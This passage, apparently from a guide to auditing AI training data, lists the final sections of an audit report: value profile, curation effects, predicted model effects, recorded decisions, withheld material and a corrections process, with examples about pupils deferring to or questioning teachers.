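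8. The value profile. It gives the number of items for and against each position, with margins of error, and lists values that the auditor looked for and didn't find. Say parents label 280 responses as telling pupils to defer and 70 as telling them to question a rule, while teachers label 200 and 50. Both groups give a stance score of 0.6, although they disagree about how often the subject comes up. For preference data, the profile treats chosen and rejected responses separately.
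9. The effects of curation. The auditor compares the data before and after each filter or rewrite, by value and by group of writers, and includes examples of what was lost.
10. The expected effects on the model. These belong in a separate section from the profile, with the method behind each prediction and the results of any trial on a smaller model. If nobody has run a trial, the report says so.
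11. The decisions and the reasons for them. The company records what it changed, which alternatives it rejected, who decided and who disagreed. "We removed 90 responses that told pupils never to question a teacher, because some concerned bullying by staff" is a reason that a parent can challenge. "We improved quality" is not.
12. Anything withheld. The report explains what is missing, why, and whether an outside auditor has seen it.
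13. Corrections and updates. The report gives a contact for people who think a label or decision is wrong, a deadline for replying to them, and the changes to the data that would require a new audit.
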